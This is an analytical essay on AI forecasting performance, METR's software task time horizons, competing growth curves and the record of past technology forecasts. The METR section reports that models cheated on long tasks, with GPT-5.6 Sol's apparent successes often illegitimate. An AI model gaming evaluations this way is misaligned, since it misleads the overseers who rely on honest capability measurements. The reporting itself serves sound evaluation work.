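Good Judgment suspects that the leading AI systems repeat market prices "with extra steps". Cassi had told the institute that its system compares each forecast with the market price and reconsiders if the two differ widely. This step lowered its Brier score by nearly 0.01, about half the gap reported in October. But the superforecasters also had the prices, and some mentioned them when explaining their answers.

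*The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous forum post with published code, calculated how much forecasters improved on the price that ForecastBench supplied. An entrant who repeated that price would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index in August 2026. The institute's own runs of standard models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. Most models would have scored higher by copying the price. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so Cassi's system did more than copy the price.

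Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market on the questions each had answered. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The correction is necessary because, among hundreds of entries, a few will look better by luck. Before the correction, 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and two of these, Cassi and the superforecasters, were clearly better. Luck would put about two of the 90 clearly ahead even if none had a real advantage.

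Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters can fairly be tested without the correction, because other people had named them before the analysis. Both then beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. The argument works for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its benchmark in 2024, but it is weaker for Cassi, because the institute named it for coming top among many entries, presumably on many of the same questions.

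The comparison was also stricter than Dominus suggests. The scoring used the price on the day forecasts were due, whereas Dominus describes the entries as failing to beat the price in their instructions. The due-date price was ten days more recent and its Brier score was about 9% lower, so some of the 442 entries may have improved on the price they received.

Cassi's lead over the superforecasters in these figures is uncertain. On market questions, Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better, a difference of 0.005. If the two estimates are independent, their confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 0.024 on that difference. This margin is larger than the 0.020 gap in overall scores that the institute had expected to close.

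The published human score can also mislead anyone who plots it over time. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The institute's scale depends on the difficulty of all the market questions in the pool, and newer questions had made the pool harder. This does not affect the ranking on any one day.

Good Judgment prefers a test by the Financial Times, in which an AI system predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions only as well as the market. It says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, citing the rate cut of September 2025. The superforecasters put the chance of that cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. If the market's figure was 92%, its Brier score was 0.006 and theirs was zero. Had the Federal Reserve not cut rates, they would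 have scored 1, the worst possible score, so one correct forecast is weak evidence of better judgement.

### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots answer the same new questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, give the professionals' average lead in points per question:

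| Contest | Professionals' lead | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

A straight line fitted to the first four contests shows the bots falling further behind by about 3.5 points a quarter, yet within a year the gap had almost closed. The early scores had margins of error of about ten points, so the bots' real progress was probably steadier than the table suggests. The summer lead of 0.26 points is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935).

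In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that standard AI models would pass its professionals by mid-2027. Standard models lag behind the best specialised bots, so those bots could tie with the professionals in 2026 without contradicting the projection.

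In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. During the contest, Metaculus users put the chance of an AI victory at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. A bot from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring but was fortieth partway through the summer.

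AI has a much clearer lead in speed and cost. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, bought a forecast from one AI system for $8 and received it in five minutes. A team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged thousands of dollars. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, estimates that AI can do a week of a person's research in half an hour.

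This lead can be valuable even if AI is no more accurate than the best people. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander's explanation is that a skilled person may need hours to find and analyse one mispriced question, while an AI system can bet on hundreds a week. The return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical user of such a system would earn.

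### How much room is left above people

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In a passage Alexander quotes, they argue that much of the error in these tasks is irreducible and that human performance is already near the limit. They think few real tasks resemble chess, where human limitations left machines a lot of room to do better.

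On this view, AI should catch up with superforecasters and then level off, so parity is not evidence against the view. Unpredictability affects people and machines alike when they have the same information, so it can only limit how far ahead the machine gets.

A large AI lead would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If AI reached 0.081 and kept improving by 0.016 a year, its score two years later would be 0.049, or 40% lower than the superforecasters'. If its scores settled near 0.08, the prediction would look right, at least for questions like ForecastBench's. Alexander expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

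In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten discusses a 2010 study that supports the idea of a nearby limit. Daniel Reeves and his co-authors found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film takings, perhaps because little else about these events was predictable. Alexander replies that sports leagues try to keep results uncertain, for instance by capping salaries so that teams are evenly matched.

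Alexander adds that Metaculus' professionals score about 0.13 Brier points better than someone who always answers 50%, while the markets in the sports study were only 0.04 better. Geopolitics is evidently more predictable than sport, but this does not show how much more of it could be predicted. He puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best people at about 70%.

Earlier improvements in human forecasting are a better reason to expect that forecasts can improve further. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. The other participants were therefore well short of the limit, and superforecasters may be too. According to the paper, uncertainty accumulates over time, as it does in weather forecasts, but a limit to prediction need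 not be close to human performance.

The limit also depends on how much a forecaster knows. For one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents that Ethiopia's election board had published. Someone who has seen such results can forecast more confidently than someone who has not, so p(1 − p) is smaller for them. If people cannot read as much as a machine in the time available, part of the error that looks irreducible to them may be avoidable.

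The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Such a large lead, which forecasting contests have not produced, is hard to reconcile with the idea that trained persuaders are near the limit. It does not quite refute the prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own self-interest, because many donors are glad to have given even though it costs them money.

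## The length of software tasks AI can complete: a trend still in dispute

Many AI forecasts now start from a chart by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR estimates how long a software task each new AI system can complete, and that length has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Researchers disagree about whether the growth will last. It is also unclear how people would score on this measure, a problem that chess ratings and forecasting scores do not have.

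### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To time each one, it pays skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people usually attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid attempts and used an expert's estimate instead.

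Each AI system attempts every task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results. If p is the system's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, the curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log2(t)

Here α is higher for more capable systems, and β describes how quickly success becomes less likely each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p is one half. The left side is then ln 1, or zero, which gives

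log2(t) = α/β

AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a system with this horizon does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

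The people METR hires also start without knowing the project. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who had worked on the same software for years might need much less time.

### The series so far

In January 2026 METR put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists newer figures from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026:

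| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
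| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The doubling time depends on where the series starts. In January, METR estimated it at 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. After METR corrected a statistical error in March, the estimate for models since 2023 became about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158). At that rate the horizon grows about sevenfold a year.

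The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives four successes in five. Since ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.386, the 50% horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(1.386/β)

In the table, this factor ranges from about four to ten. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so the 80% horizon should reach any given length some time after the 50% horizon does. For Mythos Preview, which has a factor of 5.6, the delay is about two and a half doublings, or 10 to 11 months.

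Work that nobody checks may need a success rate far above 80%. If the curve for Mythos Preview held at such high rates, the model's 99% horizon would be only three or four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Too few long tasks

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five by January 2026 and estimated the times for the rest. This is why the interval for Mythos Preview is so wide.

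Cheating makes the long tasks even harder to score. METR judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours were illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its estimated horizon ranged from about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure to more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours. METR considers none of these three estimates robust.

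METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

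How long the tasks take people is also uncertain, but this affects the doubling time less than the horizons. If every task took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. A forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis, treating the human times in several different ways. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

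### An S-curve through the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point, where growth in minutes per month is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but reported a turning point far in the future.

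A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. METR's figures at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fitted curve must therefore have been at roughly 100 minutes at its turning point in June, so its ceiling is between three and four hours.

The researchers also built a second model, in which the horizon is the product of two kinds of ability:

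horizon = γ1·b·(1 + γ2·r)

Here b is the ability of the basic language model and r is the extra ability it gains from training to reason step by step before answering. Each follows its own S-curve, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. OpenAI released the first model trained this way, o1-preview, in September 2024. On this account, progress in basic models slowed because making them larger became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the overall trend going. The fitted turning points are November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

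A product of S-curves can look like an exponential. Suppose that two abilities each grow by 10% a month while they are far below their ceilings. Their product then grows by 21% a month. When one ability levels off, the product grows by 10% a month, and when both have levelled off, it stops growing. Ge and colleagues prove a result of this kind for any number of S-curves with evenly spaced turning points.

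In the version Ge and colleagues use for the proof, the percentage growth rate can only fall. In METR's series it rose after 2023, as the doubling time became shorter. The fitted model allows for this by adding reasoning as a new factor in late 2024. But another new factor could arrive later, as happened when jet engines replaced propellers. Ge and colleagues accept this. They say that their model assumes a plateau unless another breakthrough comes, and that we can judge whether to expect one only from knowledge of the field.

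### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their average squared error, with errors measured in minutes. It was 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the product of two S-curves and 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots suggest that the single S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

This way of scoring gives most of the weight to the newest models. In METR's original figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes. A curve that gives half the correct value for both is wrong by 2.7 minutes and 69 minutes. After squaring, the error on GPT-5 counts about 650 times as much. If we measure errors in logarithms, as METR did when it fitted its line, both errors are a factor of two and count equally.

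A curve fitted to the horizons in minutes can miss most of the earlier models and still fit well overall, as long as it passes close to the last few points. In 2025 those points were rising by a similar number of minutes each month, so the nearly straight middle of an S-curve can fit them. A curve fitted to the logarithms of the horizons also has to match the early models, whose horizons rose by a similar factor each year.

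Logarithms suit the question better because exponential growth is growth by a constant factor. They also suit the uncertainty in the data. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, so each horizon could be about half or double the estimate. Scoring errors in minutes assumes that the GPT-5 estimate is accurate to within as few minutes as the GPT-4 estimate. The S-curve typically misses the points by 5 minutes, much less than their uncertainty, which suggests that it partly follows noise.

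Even with a fairer score, a close fit to the 15 models would not show which curve will predict the sixteenth. A curve with 15 adjustable numbers could pass through every point and still forecast badly. The S-curve has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested all their curves on the same data they used to fit them, and that the comparison is unfair because they fitted the curves in different ways.

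Another of their results shows how much the fitting method matters. They tried a version of the product model in which both abilities grow exponentially. METR's curve is essentially this model with the reasoning part set close to zero, so the larger model should be able to fit at least as well. Yet its squared error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's, because they fitted it to the chance of success on each task and then scored it in minutes.

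### What the next models did

The single S-curve failed almost at once. In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The preprint omitted this estimate, which was already above the curve's ceiling, although its uncertainty interval included values below the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours in February 2026, and Mythos Preview reached 17.4 hours in April.

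Part of the difference comes from METR's new set of tasks, introduced in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. But raising the ceiling by the same 55% would still leave it below six hours, and the interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours.

The product model has fared better, because its predictions for this period were almost the same as those of METR's exponential, but both were too low. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it would have been under five hours in April 2026. This error is not evidence against a later plateau, because a trend can exceed a forecast and still level off.

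The model can be tested because its equation implies that the predicted horizon will never reach four times its June 2026 level. The reasoning part reaches half its ceiling at its turning point that month, so it can at most double afterwards. Basic ability passed half its ceiling in 2024, so it can't double again. A horizon that doubles every 129 days, by contrast, would quadruple by about February 2027. METR's longer tasks should make this easier to check, if METR can solve the problem of cheating.

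### How long an unexplained trend lasts

In May 2026 Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten put the paper at the top of his list of cases where forecasters had predicted an S-curve too early, ahead of the failed predictions about solar power and birth rates. This was harsh, because Ge and colleagues had called continued exponential growth plausible and said that they were not making a rigorous forecast. Alexander makes a better argument when he asks what people who expect a plateau are basing that on. He thinks those who claim to understand the causes of progress should have worked out how fast data centres and algorithms will improve, and those who don't should rely on Lindy's law and expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has.

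The law's formula follows from its assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If a is the trend's present age and T is the age at which it will end, then the fraction of its life that has passed, a/T, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least another t years if a/T is no more than a/(a + t), which has probability a/(a + t). Alexander dates the trend from 2019, so a is 7, and his 22% chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9. Setting t equal to a gives the trend an even chance of lasting at least seven more years.

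"As long again" is only the median. The mean is infinite, because the formula leaves too much probability for extremely long lives. A similar formula, (a/(a + t))², gives a mean of seven more years and a 40% chance of an end within two years. Alexander says he does not know what his choice of formula, a Pareto distribution, means in the case of AI.

The age of the trend is also open to dispute. If it began in 2017, the year Alexander gives for the first GPT model, the chance that it ends within two years is 18%. If the relevant trend is the faster growth since 2024, it was about two years old when he wrote, and the chance is 50%. The rule also counts a sudden speed-up as an end, just as it does a levelling off, so the 22% is not the probability of a plateau.

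In 1965 the airspeed record had been rising for 62 years, and the rule would have given a chance of about 15% that it would stop rising within 11 years. In 2000 processor clock rates had been rising for 29 years, and the rule would have given the same chance that they would stop rising within five. Both trends stopped within those periods. These two cases don't refute the rule, since people remember them because the growth stopped. But engineers in 2000 knew that chips were getting too hot, which was a better reason for doubt than the age of the trend. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better than using the rule. He notes that forecasters who have studied AI progress closely expect it to continue at the present rate for at least a few more years.

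### Whether every doubling is worth the same

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal progress. METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the difficulty of each task from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes.

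Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When a system is in the easy range, a small gain in ability makes many more tasks possible at about the same time, so its horizon jumps.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by fitting them to four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Their two models did better than METR's approach on all 12 scores they used. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so their work changes the estimates for the GPT-4 period much more than the recent ones.

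They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They plotted their own estimates of each system's ability, which are not measured in minutes, and after rescaling, the points lay almost exactly on METR's. The flat stretch alone therefore does not explain the trend.

Recent growth supports this too. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, so the horizon doubled about every 80 days between it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of that rise was in the easy range. Difficulty rises steeply with length in the range between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, yet the horizon still doubled about every 100 days. The easy range may have exaggerated the speed-up of 2024, but it cannot explain why growth stayed fast afterwards.

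Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, goes further, arguing that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, the way a degree always represents the same change in temperature. If he is right, "AI is improving exponentially" is only a claim about a particular measure. Readers can still use METR's chart to answer narrower questions, such as when AI will probably complete week-long tasks of the kind METR sets.

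### Shorter horizons in real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Most jobs have neither, and METR itself found that AI did much worse when the work was judged as a whole. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's horizon in real research is far shorter than METR's chart suggests and is growing more slowly than forecasts based on the chart predict.

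His evidence includes OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates that AI agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. METR had already measured a 50% horizon of 12 hours for a model released in February.

METR's formula gives a rough estimate of the growth in between. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, OpenAI's 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months. That is one doubling every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 129 days. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This agrees with Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But the calculation extends the curve far below the shortest tasks in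 the figures, so it supports that claim only weakly.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because AI can improve exponentially on tasks that a program can mark and still be several years behind on work that people have to judge. This challenges the convergence argument's premise that the measure captures the task.

### If the human level is infinite

METR defines a task's length as the time people need to finish it. If people can complete a task of any length given enough time, their horizon has no upper limit, and exponential growth never reaches it. An AI horizon that doubles every 129 days is still finite after a century. The usual problem is instead that the machine's ceiling is too low.

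The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, therefore uses faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes D days and each later one takes a fraction q of the time before it. All the doublings together take

D + Dq + Dq² + … = D/(1 − q)

If the first doubling takes 129 days and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,290 days, or about three and a half years. Stine used the same kind of curve when he forecast near-infinite speeds by 1982.

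Such a curve is better justified here than it was for vehicles. A two-year project may require few abilities that a one-year project does not, since people divide both into shorter pieces and keep notes. If difficulty levels off for long tasks as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a modest gain in ability could let AI complete tasks of any length. The difficulty of raising a vehicle's speed does not level off this way, because going twice as fast always takes more energy.

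Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off in this way. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it could equally rise more steeply beyond current tasks. A long project may require someone to notice after six months that the original plan was wrong, and the weak results on judgement in METR's November update suggest that this would be hard for models.

The date is also very sensitive to q. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after about seven years. If each is 15% shorter, it does so after 2.4 years. These cases are hard to tell apart from early data. With doublings that shrink by 10%, the third ends only 37 days sooner than it would if the doubling time stayed constant, while the confidence interval for METR's doubling time is 54 days wide.

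The evidence so far does not clearly favour either exponential or faster-than-exponential growth. Using models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date. In August 2025 a commenter on the forum page *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* gave an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had so far reached only 25 minutes. The best model in Metavert's table at the end of 2025 had reached 66 minutes. Four months later Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours, which was much closer to the line's value for December, but the line had risen further by then.

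The doubling time shortened around 2024, but a single change from a slower exponential to a faster one would explain that. Continuous acceleration should have shortened it further in 2025 and 2026, and METR's figures show no sign of this.

Another measure does show a more recent acceleration. METR reported in November 2026 that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. If better AI keeps speeding up development of the next models, growth could stay faster than exponential for some time. But these scores don't measure time horizons, and one increase in the rate does not show that the rate will keep rising.

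It may also be wrong to treat the human level as infinite, because people fail at long tasks too. METR calculates task lengths from successful attempts only, so these data do not show how often people succeed. A programmer who completes half of the year-long projects she starts alone has a 50% horizon of about a year. A large company can manage longer projects, but that compares one AI system with a company.

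Against any finite human level, ordinary exponential growth is enough. Starting from Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours in April 2026, the crossing formula gives these dates:

| Human level | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | late 2028 | late 2029 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | mid-2030 | late 2032 |

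A career is 480 times as long as a month, but at the faster rate the horizon reaches a career only about three years after it reaches a month. The date therefore depends less on whether the human level is a year or a lifetime than on whether the doublings continue. The dates apply only to tasks like METR's, at a 50% chance of success, and to confirm any of them METR would need to know how long people take to do much longer tasks.

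## How well technology forecasts have done overall

The projected dates for AI's time horizon hold only if the doublings continue, and earlier trends have not always continued. Chess ratings stayed near their trend line until a program beat the champion, but aircraft speeds and processor clock rates fell far below theirs. We can't learn how often extrapolation works by counting such cases, because people remember the forecasts that came strikingly true or failed badly and forget the unremarkable ones, such as a roughly correct forecast that aluminium would get 2% cheaper every year.

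People who think of computers may trust trends too much, just as those who think of supersonic airliners will trust them too little. The economist John Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, suspected that electronics had led people to trust trends too much. He wrote that a forecaster who in 1966 had projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated change only in electronics.

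A fairer test takes a list of forecasts that somebody wrote down before anyone knew the outcomes, and scores every one of them.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% were accurate by this standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

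The experts gave their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They rated human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the worst. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright suggested that computing was easier to predict because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. His explanation favours extrapolating trends that are already well established, although he offered it after seeing the results.

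Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident about their list of one hundred innovations. They wrote that for each one a responsible expert could be found who thought it very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser admits that this wording is ambiguous, but he notes that they gave odds of up to five to one, or 83%, to innovations on a second list of 25 "less likely" ones. They must have thought the first hundred more likely than that, yet fewer than half came true.

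### Trends against expert opinion

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter rule, counting a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could therefore be off by up to three years. Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38 to 39% of the time and longer ones only 14%, even though the rule gives longer forecasts more room for error.

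One of the researchers, Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, later applied the same rule to forecasts at least ten years ahead, on subjects from space technology to population. Her team extracted 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and could establish what had happened for 435 of them. The main methods did as follows:

| Method | Forecasts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
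| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Following a trend is probably more reliable than asking experts, since Fye and colleagues also found quantitative methods more accurate. The advantage appears threefold here, but its true size is uncertain. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report, and about half of the quantitative trend forecasts were United Nations projections of urban and rural population. A single NASA document supplied half of the successes for quantitative trends. Without it, their success rate falls to about 37%, no better than that of models.

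Mullins found no difference in success rate between forecasts of ten years (34%), 11 to 20 years (33%) and more than 20 years (36%). The 30% rule allows a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine years, so equal success rates imply that errors in the date grow roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast.

### Military technology in 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported much better results. Ten senior US Army scientists scored 81 forecasts for 2020 on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecasts came from five authors of the 1990s, one of whom had written a novel, and their average score was 0.76.

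Differences in scoring probably explain most of the gap from Fye and colleagues' 14%. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if a tested system existed in any technologically developed country by 2020, however early it had arrived and even if no army had adopted it. If a forecaster in 1995 expected guided mortar rounds by 2020 and they appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count a success. Mullins would count a failure, because the rounds came 15 years early on a 25-year forecast. The Army scientists could also give partial credit, and they judged the forecasts about two years before 2020.

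The 38 forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Nothing above explains this gap, and it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0044). Albright had found a similar gap in forecasts made thirty years earlier.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that arrived unpredicted. A forecaster can score well on such a test by making only safe predictions.

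### Which curve predicts costs best

The forecasts in the studies above mix trends with guesses, and few came from an explicit curve. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested curves directly in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. They hid all data after some past year, fitted a curve to the earlier data and compared its predictions with what happened, a method called hindcasting.

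They compared six proposed laws. The general form of Moore's law says that cost falls exponentially with time t:

cost = C·e^(−at)

Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, says that cost depends on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

cost = C·x^(−w)

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is total production. If w is 0.32, each doubling of total production lowers the cost by 20%. Under Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time, in proportion to e^(−at). The two laws agree closely because total production usually grows exponentially. If x grows as e^(gt), then x^(−w) is e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a equal to wg.

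The laws still differ in that Moore's law implies costs fall over time whatever anyone does, while Wright's law implies they stop falling when production stops. The test also favoured Wright's law, because the researchers made its forecasts using actual production figures for the years being predicted, which a real forecaster would have to guess. The follow-up *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that even with this help the errors of the two laws were highly correlated.

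The law that combined time and total production fitted past costs well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The single S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons also matched past data well but predicted badly.

Nagy and colleagues also dispute Bill Gates's view, which they quote, that exponential improvement is rare outside computing. In their data, many technologies improve exponentially, and computing differs mainly in improving faster. If they are right, Kay's exception was a difference in speed. A technology that gets 5% cheaper each year takes about 14 years to halve in cost, so people may not notice that its improvement is exponential.

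### From a crossing date to a range of dates

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They work with y, the logarithm of cost. In their model, a random walk with drift, y changes every year by a constant μ plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n

The shocks accumulate. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the changes over the past m years, then projects that trend forward from the latest price.

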